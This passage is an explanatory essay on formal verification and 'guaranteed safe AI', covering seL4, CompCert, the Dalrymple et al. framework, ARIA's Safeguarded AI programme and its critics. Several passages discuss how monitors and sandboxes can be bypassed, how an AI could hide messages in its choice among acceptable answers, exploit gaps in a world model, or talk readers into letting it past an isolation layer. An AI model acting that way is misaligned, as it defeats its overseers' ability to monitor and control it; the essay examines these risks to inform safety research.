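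Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, describes the kernel as "bug-free in a strong sense (subject to assumptions)". People often ignore the words in brackets. Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP*, found more than 8,300 web pages that mentioned seL4 along with words such as "unhackable" or "bug free", although the project's own website explained that the proofs don't guarantee this.

The C compiler CompCert comes with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves like the source code. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested CompCert and ten other compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results. If two differed, at least one compiler was wrong. They reported more than 325 bugs in all.

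CompCert's errors lay outside its verified parts. Six bugs that produced wrong code were in the front end, which reads the source code and was not yet verified. Two other bugs came from an incomplete model of the PowerPC processor. One of the processor's instructions has room for only a 16-bit number, but the model left out this limit, so CompCert sometimes produced larger numbers, which another program in the chain rejected. The developer then verified more of the front end, and about six years of processor time spent testing the next version found no cases of wrong code. Yang and colleagues found such cases in every other compiler they tested.

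Verified code can also go wrong when it calls ordinary code. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, give the example of a function that counts how often a program has called it, returning 1 the first time and 2 the second. The proof assistant treats the function as a mathematical one, which always gives the same result for the same input, so it can prove the two results equal.

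Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three systems in which several computers keep copies of the same data. They found 16 bugs:

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code that connects the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A server crashes if a request arrives in pieces |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool can accept an incorrect program |
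| Specifications | 2 | The system may carry out a request twice |
| Verified protocols | 0 | |

One of the systems assumed that the network never duplicates a message, but it used a kind of connection that sometimes does. An old message could therefore overwrite a newer one, and a user might see the answer to a question but not the question. Fonseca and colleagues looked for errors in the protocols for more than eight months and found none. The study is small and the systems were research prototypes, but unverified systems often fail in their complicated protocols, so the absence of such errors is good evidence that the proofs worked.

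Most of the 16 bugs lay in a few hundred lines of code at the edges of the verified parts, where testing is practical. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that could detect 13 of them automatically. *Keel* (2026) takes the same approach to a verified program that checks certificates for extensions to the Linux kernel, and reports that the program received about 64 million test certificates without crashing. These tests check whether the compiled program behaves on a real computer as the proof's model of C predicts, though they add nothing to the theorem. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports that random testing also led to fifty repairs in Frama-C, a tool for verifying C programs, and that Frama-C in turn exposed bugs in Csmith.

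AI now writes some of the code that people have to trust when they rely on a proof. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes AI agents that built verified checkers. Nobody read the trusted code that interprets the checkers' input files. Almost all the agents used the same model, so they may have made the same mistakes. Reviewers found defects in the specifications and in the published standards they were based on.

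### An attacker with an option the model left out

Bugs like these appear by accident, but an attacker deliberately looks for differences between the model and the real system. Rivest's trick against Rabin's encryption scheme is an example. In this scheme, the user chooses two large primes, keeps them secret and publishes their product *n*. To encrypt a number, the sender squares it, divides by *n* and sends the remainder. To decrypt it, the user must find a number whose square leaves that remainder, and there are usually four. Rabin's proof shows how anyone who can find these numbers can also factor *n*.

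An attacker can use this proof as a recipe. Suppose *n* is 77:

1. The attacker chooses 10. Its square is 100, which leaves a remainder of 23.
2. The attacker tricks the user into decrypting 23. The four possible answers are 10, 32, 45 and 67.
3. If the user answers 45, the attacker subtracts 10 and gets 35. The largest number that divides both 35 and 77 is 7, so the secret primes are 7 and 11.

The answer 32 also works, but 10 and 67 reveal nothing, so the trick succeeds about half the time. It works just as well with primes hundreds of digits long. Rabin's theorem is still true, but his model didn't include this kind of attack.

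Other attackers have exploited details that a model left out. MIRI mentions a 1998 attack on an early version of the RSA encryption system that relied on the error messages after failed attempts, as well as attacks that measure a computer's power consumption. Murray and van Oorschot describe Rowhammer, in which a program changes memory cells without writing to them, which formal models usually assume is impossible. The Spectre attack of 2018 exploits processors that guess which instructions come next. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in its cache.

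An AI that searches for the fastest plan can exploit errors in a model without being hostile, just as it can exploit a classifier's mistakes. If the model wrongly predicts that skipping an inspection is harmless, the AI will tend to skip it.

### Effects that pass through people

Barwise thought that programs and computers were unusually easy to model, because people build them and understand them well. He was much more worried about modelling their users, and wrote that modelling the computer or the solar system "is a piece of cake" by comparison. A good model of a user might have to include her beliefs about the program, her wishes and whether she can handle a mouse quickly.

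People, unlike mechanical parts, also react to the system and to what others tell them about it. A hospital that hears its pumps are "provably safe" may assign fewer nurses to watch them, even though the pumps may have been safe only because nurses noticed problems. Similarly, if an AI tells a million drivers that a road will be empty, they will fill it, even if the prediction would otherwise have been correct.

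Proponents of guaranteed safe AI want proofs about an AI's wider effects. Such a proof requires a world model, which is a mathematical description of the environment and how the AI's actions affect it. Engineers can write equations for a valve and test them on thousands of copies. Nobody has equally accurate equations for a hospital, a market or a government, and many of the most important situations happen only once.

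### Proving something for every model in a set

One answer is to define a set of models that includes everything people can't rule out, and to prove that the property holds for all of them. Klein and colleagues did this for the programs that run on seL4. In their model, such a program can change the memory it has access to in any way, so the theorem covers malicious programs without anyone having to predict what they would do. As *Pre-QED* (2026) explains, the no-crash proofs for open-source libraries likewise cover every response that the modelled operating system can give.

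The cost is usually extra caution. Suppose that nobody knows exactly how much of a drug each stroke of the infusion pump delivers, and that the patient must never get more than 10 milligrams. The program has to plan for the largest possible stroke:

| Most that one stroke might deliver | Strokes allowed | Dose if each stroke delivers 2 mg |
|---|---|---|
| 2 mg | 5 | 10 mg |
| 2.5 mg | 4 | 8 mg |
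| 5 mg | 2 | 4 mg |
| No limit | 0 | 0 mg |

The pump in the last row is safe in the theorem's sense but useless. If the patient also needs a minimum dose, meeting the requirements may become impossible. Suppose each stroke delivers between 1.5 and 2.5 milligrams and the patient needs at least 7. Four strokes might deliver only 6 milligrams, and five might deliver 12.5, so no fixed number of strokes can be proved to meet the requirements.

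The same method works with probabilities. If engineers know only that a valve sticks in between 1 and 50 of every 10,000 treatments, they can use 50 in the proof. A single estimate of 25 would give a lower figure for the risk but hide the engineers' uncertainty.

seL4 can allow for any behaviour by user programs at little cost, because it controls which parts of the memory they can reach. Nothing limits people's responses in this way. If a model allows readers to respond to a message in any way they could, some reader might respond to even the kindest message by hurting someone. An AI that had to prevent this in every case could never send a message. A useful set therefore has to exclude some responses as too unlikely, and it may exclude one that actually happens.

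### A 1 per cent doubt about the model

Suppose a proof shows that the probability of serious harm is at most one in a million if the model is right, and that there is a 1 per cent chance that the model is wrong. In that case the proof gives no information, so a guaranteed bound has to allow for certain harm. If *p* is the bound from the proof and *q* the probability that the model is wrong, then

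P(harm) ≤ (1 − *q*) × *p* + *q* = 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 ≈ 0.01

The overall bound is about 1 per cent, ten thousand times the figure in the theorem. Proving a bound of one in a billion would hardly change the overall bound, but reducing the doubt about the model to 0.1 per cent would cut it tenfold.

This 1 per cent is an upper limit on the risk. Every model is wrong in some details, but *q* should count only errors that invalidate the bound, and even those may do no harm. If one in ten of them led to harm, the actual risk would be about 0.1 per cent. But the one-in-ten figure would need separate evidence, because the proof doesn't supply any.

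The doubt also doesn't average out when many people use the same model. If a thousand hospitals rely on one model of a valve, there is a 1 per cent chance that all thousand lack the protection they expect.

Testing can reduce the doubt if the errors show up often. Suppose that a wrong model would cause visible trouble in one treatment in ten. After 50 treatments without trouble, the chance that the model is wrong falls from 1 per cent to about 1 in 19,000. If the trouble would appear in only one treatment in 10,000, the same 50 treatments reduce the chance only from 1 per cent to 0.995 per cent, which is little reassurance if the rare failure would be catastrophic.

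The proof is still useful, because without it there would be a risk of programming errors as well as the risk that the model is wrong. Murray and van Oorschot quote a remark that a formal guarantee "concentrates [remaining] doubt on the assumptions". This helps most when people can check the assumptions, as they can for a valve.

### Watching for assumptions that fail

People can also check some assumptions while a system is running. Suppose the pump's chamber holds only 5 milligrams, so no stroke can deliver more. Without measurements, the program may make only two strokes, which normally deliver 4 milligrams. With a reliable flow sensor, it can allow another stroke whenever the measured total is at most 5 milligrams, because even the largest possible stroke would then keep the total within 10. If each stroke delivers 2 milligrams, the pump can now make three strokes and deliver 6 milligrams,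 with the same guarantee that the total won't exceed 10.

The program must leave room for one more bad stroke because the sensor can measure a stroke only after it has happened. It also needs a safe response to a bad stroke. A pump can stop and alert a nurse, but nobody can recall a message that millions of people have read, and an aircraft can't stop in mid-air.

In the calculation with the 1 per cent doubt, a monitor that caught nine in ten model failures in time would reduce the overall bound to about 0.1 per cent. A figure such as nine in ten is hard to justify, since a monitor can detect only the kinds of failure that someone has thought to measure. The flow sensor would detect a worn valve but not a bag containing the wrong drug. Before researchers discovered Spectre, nobody would have built a monitor to detect its traces in the cache. The sensor itself can fail, so the proof now also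 depends on a model of the sensor.

A sandbox is also a monitor, since it watches a program and blocks forbidden steps. Kang and Kim note that it can block only what passes through it. If the program has only a few ways out, people can list them and compare the list with the real system. Otherwise they need a proof that every way out passes through the monitor, and that proof again depends on a model of the system. In July 2026 the registry was a way out that the monitor did not control.

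## Guaranteed safe AI and the dispute over it

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes to base the safety of advanced AI on three parts: a model of the effects of an AI's plan, a definition of the harm to avoid, and a way to check the plan against both. A monitor that covers every output channel of a computer can block forbidden steps, but it can't determine whether a permitted message or plan will hurt someone later. Determining that requires all three parts.

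The 17 co-authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the most prominent AI researchers, as well as Tegmark, Omohundro and Halpern. They argue that testing can't give enough assurance. OpenAI spent months testing ChatGPT, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Their model for a better approach is bridge engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but once engineers understood the theory, the failure rate fell below 0.4 per cent per decade. The comparison works best where a similar theory exists, as it does for how a valve behaves, and less well for chatbots, because no such theory covers how people respond to their advice.

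### What each part takes in and gives out

The world model takes an output of the AI, such as a plan or a control signal, and the situation in which the AI produced it. It gives the possible consequences, with probabilities where people can justify them and ranges where they can't. The specification separates acceptable consequences from unacceptable ones and sets a limit on how likely the unacceptable ones may be. The verifier takes the world model, the specification and either a single output or the whole AI system. If it can show that the limit holds, it gives a guarantee that others can check. The guarantee doesn't depend on how developers built the AI or whether anyone understands its weights.

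The definition has three further requirements. The specification should express a level of risk that society has chosen, ideally through public deliberation. The guarantee must be quantitative, but it can be a proven limit on a probability. The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and where it can't be exact, it should overestimate the range of possibilities. Most of the dispute is about this last requirement.

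Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Part | Near the bottom | In the middle | At the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0 to 5) | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 3: causal models that experts have fully audited | 5: no model, because the property holds in every possible world |
| Specification (0 to 7) | 1: a panel of people judges the system | 4: a logical formula that contains learned predicates | 7: everything that people might want, in every context |
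| Verifier (0 to 10) | 1: improvised tests | 5: an automated search for failures that uses the system's internal states | 10: a proven limit on the risk, with a proof short enough for people to read |

They consider only the top three levels of verifier strong enough. At level 8, a formula describes how much the tests have left uncovered, and at level 9 the verifier proves an upper limit on the probability of failure. They regard level 9 as sufficient for formal proofs, since people can rely on a small proof checker instead of reading the proof.

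The levels don't measure how feasible an approach is, and a high level for one part doesn't make up for a low level for another. For example, the no-crash proofs for open-source libraries have a verifier at level 9, but their specification belongs at level 3, which covers limited properties that are easy to state formally.

### How a limit on harm would result

Suppose an AI adjusts a region's power stations every hour, and the specification forbids blackouts. A verifier proves that the AI's policy never causes one in the world model. But the model may be wrong, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest including that doubt in the guarantee. If the chance that the model fails in any one step is at most ε, the policy should satisfy the specification in the real world for *n* steps with a probability of at least

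(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is 1 in 100,000 per hour, the guarantee is 99.98 per cent for a day but only about 92 per cent for a year. One proposed remedy is to approve an AI for a short period and shut it down or switch it to a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. Renewing the same proof every day wouldn't improve the figure for the year, because 365 daily risks add up to the same total. Renewal helps if engineers use each day's measurements to correct the model, which lowers ε.

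The proof doesn't supply ε. Engineers may be able to estimate it for a power grid from long records. For an AI that does something new, any estimate would be largely a guess, and the guarantee can't be more reliable than that guess.

### A small program translated from C into Rust

Dalrymple and colleagues outline eight applications. One is for a language model to translate programs from C into Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. For example, a C program that searches a sorted list might find the middle of a range of positions by calculating (*low* + *high*)/2, rounded down. The usual format for whole numbers on such a machine has a maximum of 2,147,483,647. The three parts might then look like this:

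1. The world model describes how others may use the program. Here *low* and *high* can be any whole numbers from 0 to one billion, with *low* no greater than *high*. An attacker may choose the numbers but can't alter the computer's memory.
2. The specification requires that the Rust version always gives the same answer as the C version, and that no calculation exceeds the maximum.
3. The language model proposes the Rust formula *low* + (*high* − *low*)/2, with the division rounded down.
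4. The verifier needs a proof for all permitted inputs. In the C version, *low* + *high* is at most two billion, which is below the maximum. In the Rust version, no intermediate result exceeds *high*. The answers agree because adding the whole number *low* before rounding down has the same effect as adding it afterwards.

The certificate is this argument written in a formal language, and a proof checker can confirm it in a fraction of a second. If lists could have two billion entries, *low* + *high* could exceed the maximum and the C version could fail. No Rust program could then satisfy the specification, because it would have to both reproduce the C program's fault and avoid it, so someone would have to decide what the C program should have done.

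Every part of this example is achievable because the world model only has to cover the range of inputs and the powers of an attacker. Other applications on the list need models and specifications that nobody can write today. A medical adviser requires "a model of the human body", and an AI that designs climate interventions has to keep ecosystems healthy.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has been trying to put the idea into practice. Dalrymple (2023) proposed to ARIA that scientific world models combined with mathematical proofs might let people benefit from powerful AI without harm. The resulting £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, started in mid-2024 and is planned to end in late 2027.

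ARIA's original plan had three parts. Mathematicians and programmers would create languages and software for world models, specifications and certificates. A non-profit would receive £18 million to develop AI that could use these tools. Other teams would apply the resulting "gatekeeper" to problems such as energy networks and clinical trials. ARIA hoped a successful demonstration would help build a consensus that powerful AI should act in the world only through such gatekeepers.

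ARIA cancelled the £18 million competition in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. In an interview published by ARIA, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that new models had repeatedly exceeded his expectations. He now expected ordinary AI development to produce many of the abilities that the competition was meant to fund, and thought he would probably have selected no winner.

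ARIA then also dropped the planned second round of physical applications. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme was meant to demonstrate a safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chatbot, on the assumption that companies might not make risky AI openly available, but they did. By May 2026, Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 framework, had succeeded Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple had become an adviser. Her revised plan of that month, *Safeguarded AI*, adds that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The £18 million went to the tools, and the applications now start with cybersecurity.

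ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a £20 million call for proposals, describes how the new projects work. A team has six weeks to build a piece of security software and prove its main properties. An independent team then attacks it for a week, and in the eighth week they review the results and choose a harder target. ARIA includes the attackers because the specification may be incomplete, the list of threats may omit a real one, and the assumptions may fail in use. It is funding eight such projects, on subjects from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices.

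In August 2026 ARIA regrouped all its research into seven areas, and "Mathematics for Safe AI", which included the programme, became part of "Trust Everything, Everywhere". ARIA's chief executive explains in *Opportunity spaces* that directors in different fields kept arriving at the same technologies, and that every live project continues as planned. The new area also includes Scaling Trust, a programme of nearly £50 million on secure cooperation between AI agents. ARIA's *Trust Everything, Everywhere* page lists both programmes as open for funding.

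The results so far are mostly foundational. ARIA has funded 22 theory projects, many on mathematical languages for describing uncertain systems, and ARIA's *Funded projects* now lists several as closed. The application ARIA presents most prominently concerns the supply of medicines. Its team has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of supply chains, but ARIA's list of the team's achievements doesn't include a certified plan.

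The programme has therefore moved towards the uses that its critics always considered realistic. ARIA changed course because of the speed of AI progress and the politics of deployment, not because a world model had failed, so the change doesn't prove the critics right. But it also means that the programme has not carried out the test that would have mattered most to the dispute, which was to produce a guarantee for an AI acting on a complicated physical system.

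### Can anyone model a virus or a reader?

Andrew Dickson, one of the critics, starts with the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to rule out certain faults in the program, but their proofs did not cover the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. Perfect software would therefore reduce the failure rate only from about 50 to 40 per cent.

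Dickson expects the rest of the risk to be much harder to cover when an AI affects living things. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that an AI could certify that the risk from making a given DNA sequence is below a set limit. Dickson argues that predicting what a new virus does to people would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, whereas a person has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a body would also require data about its starting state. Scientists who mapped a millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data, so mapping a whole brain in the same detail would produce a million times as much.

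Society is even harder to model. Someone might post a chatbot's paragraph online, put it in a speech or send it to one person, so the modeller can't know whose mind to simulate. Even a genuine photograph can mislead people when someone shows it out of context.

Ammann replied in 2025 that a guarantee doesn't need an exact prediction. For example, a model can correctly keep a temperature's upper bound at 50 degrees without predicting the temperature itself. For viruses, she proposes checking whether any viral protein could help the virus enter a human cell through a protein on the cell's surface. If a virus had 30 proteins and cells had 5,000 surface proteins, this would mean checking 150,000 pairs, each in a tiny patch of membrane, without simulating a whole body. Because the check errs on the side of caution, it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

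This counters the claim that only a complete simulation would be enough. It doesn't show that the smaller check is possible, since someone would have to prove for every pair that the proteins cannot interact in a dangerous way. The smaller check would also miss a toxin that does its damage outside cells, or a virus that destroys crops.

Omohundro's approach, which he developed with Tegmark, avoids most of the biology. They want machines that provably can't make *certain* pathogens, with hardware that erases its secret keys if anyone tampers with it. For instance, a machine could refuse every order that has 50 consecutive letters in common with a listed pathogen. A defender of the framework has accused Dickson of attacking a much broader claim than this one. But Dalrymple and colleagues make the broad claim too, since one of their examples requires the AI to reject any sequence that someone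 could use to produce substances harmful to health. The argument about DNA is really about three different theorems:

| What the theorem would guarantee | What the model has to describe | Prospects |
|---|---|---|
| The machine never makes a sequence that matches a fixed list | The machine | Within reach of current methods |
| It never makes a virus that can enter human cells | Interactions between proteins | An unsolved problem in biology |
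| It never makes anything that could harm people | Bodies, ecosystems and what people do with the product | Nobody knows how to begin |

The list would stop someone from ordering smallpox, but not a new pathogen that resembles nothing on it.

Dickson also asks how a buyer would know that a proof describes the machine in front of them and not a slightly different one with a hidden fault. The user of an online chatbot can't inspect anything. Ammann answers that cryptographic methods can tie a certificate to a particular system, but she accepts that the hardware must then be trustworthy. Her 2026 plan still lists this as an open problem.

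### Has the problem only moved?

Hatfield-Dodds, who wrote *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), likes formal methods. He maintains Hypothesis, a widely used tool that tests programs with random inputs, and he attended the workshop where the 2024 framework took shape. His main objection is that adding a world model and a specification doesn't solve the problem: "you've just moved it around a bit". People now have to be convinced that the world model matches the world closely enough, instead of that the AI is safe. He would rather spend the effort asking directly what could go wrong and why.

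Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated this objection. They argue that every plan for safe AI relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model only makes those beliefs explicit. They also argue that if an AI can carry out a complicated plan against humanity, it must be possible to model the world accurately enough for safety.

Their first argument is good but limited. Moving the problem is worthwhile if what remains in doubt is easier to inspect, as when a proof about a pump leaves only its valves and sensors in doubt. With a chatbot, what remains in doubt is how millions of readers will react, which is no easier to inspect than the chatbot was. The argument about dangerous AI is weaker, because an AI could accurately predict one route to its goal without anyone having a model that covers every harmful consequence of every action.

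Hatfield-Dodds also thinks it is impossible to reason formally about the weights of large models, and Ammann largely agrees. The guarantees she proposes apply to the AI's proposals, which a gatekeeper checks against the world model. The AI could still hide a message in its choice among acceptable answers. If 1,024 delivery schedules all satisfy the specification, choosing one of them can convey 10 bits, and a hundred such choices can convey a sentence or two. To prevent this, Ammann would require a proof that only one answer is acceptable. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. This works for problems with a single best solution, but hardly for tasks like writing an essay, which have many acceptable answers.

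A third proposal is to use AI only to write verified software, which then does the work. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes the software but expects learned systems to remain better at many tasks, so their risks would persist. He also thinks a world with only passive AI tools would be unstable, because anyone can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action. Ammann doesn't present the framework as a complete solution. A proof that a tool is safe can't stop someone from building an unsafe agent out of it, so preventing that takes laws or control over hardware.

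After Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds complained that advocates describe well-understood, closed domains when they argue that guarantees are feasible, but current and near-future general AI when they argue that guarantees are necessary. This complaint is fair, and it explains why the two sides so often seem to talk past each other. He was wrong to add that monitoring a system would be pointless if people really had a guarantee, because a guarantee that depends on a model is more useful when something checks the model's assumptions.

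### Where the two sides agree

Little dispute remains over verifying software. Dickson wants more verification of the programs that run power plants and waterworks, and Hatfield-Dodds wants it used alongside other safety methods. Proofcraft (2026), the company that maintains many of seL4's proofs, announced in August that it had proved confidentiality for the kernel on 64-bit Arm processors. Together with the earlier proofs, this shows that, under the published assumptions, a compromised program can't use the kernel to spy on or corrupt the programs it is isolated from. Hardware is similar but requires more assumptions about manufacturing and tampering.

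Power grids, factories and vehicles are intermediate cases. Engineers know the physics well, and a design that Ammann describes reduces what they have to prove. An advanced AI controls the grid, with a simple, well-understood controller as a backup. The verifier only has to show that the backup could still bring the grid back to safety after the AI's next couple of steps, rather than that everything the AI will ever do is safe. If it can't show this, the backup takes over. Dickson would call the result an estimate because the model of the grid is approximate, while Ammann would call it a guarantee relative to a cautious model. This is mostly a disagreement about wording, as long as whoever sells the system states the assumptions.

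The main disagreement concerns general AI that persuades, advises, trades or does research among people, though Ammann concedes much here too. She considers the framework unsuitable for making chatbots safe and for problems that depend on what particular people do, and recommends it for areas with solid science behind them. She hopes that many narrow systems could together provide much of the benefit of a general one. Neither side has a good estimate of how much of the economy such systems could cover.

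Narrow proofs can still limit a general AI from outside. For example, a proof about an isolation layer covers what the AI can reach through the computer, but not what it can achieve by talking to the people who read its output, who may be able to let it past the isolation layer.

ARIA limits its cybersecurity work in the same way. It includes only attacks that consist of "sending bits through wires", and excludes those that rely on deceived employees, wrongly configured systems or tampered supplies. According to estimates it cites, the included attacks account for 30 to 40 per cent of the cost of cyberattacks, so even stopping all of them would leave most of the damage to other defences.

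### What cheap proofs change

In 2024 both sides assumed that proofs required great effort. Dalrymple and colleagues called the burden of proving even simple properties of software "very high". They suggested training a special AI only on mathematics and computer science, which would interact only with a proof checker and never learn enough about the outside world to be dangerous. General-purpose models have since made that plan obsolete, as the Fermat proof and the 180 million lines for open-source libraries show. This removes the strongest practical objection to verifying software and weakens Dickson's prediction that AI would give major help against serious threats only once it was superintelligent.

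Using current models to write proofs also removes a safeguard, because the proposed mathematical AI would have had little knowledge and few opportunities that it could misuse. Current models know about the world, run programs and have found flaws in proof checkers. Independent checkers therefore matter more than they would have under the original plan.

Making proofs easier to produce helps much less with the world model and the specification. ARIA's call cites a 2025 benchmark in which language models wrote verified programs for 82 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification, and 27 per cent in Lean. Every task came with a specification. In his original critique, Dickson granted that AI would help with theorem proving, but said the difficulty lay in modelling and specification. Ammann now also writes that as proofs multiply, trust concentrates in "the specs and surrounding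 assumptions", and ARIA is funding tools that help people examine them.

AI can write world models too, and Dalrymple and colleagues expect it to. A language model could draft a thousand models of a hospital in an afternoon and prove a policy safe in all of them. But no program can check a model of a hospital the way a proof assistant's kernel checks a proof. Someone has to compare the model with what happens in hospitals, and AI doesn't shorten the time it takes to observe rare disasters. If all the models omit the same thing, such as how nurses react to a "provably safe" pump, proving the policy safe in all of them is no better than proving it safe in one.

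Hatfield-Dodds has said that a working demonstration would persuade him more than any number of detailed papers. Several such demonstrations now exist for software. ARIA's cancelled funding round might have produced one for an AI that runs part of an energy network or a clinical trial. To be convincing, that demonstration would have to show how often its world model was wrong as well as what its verifier had proved.
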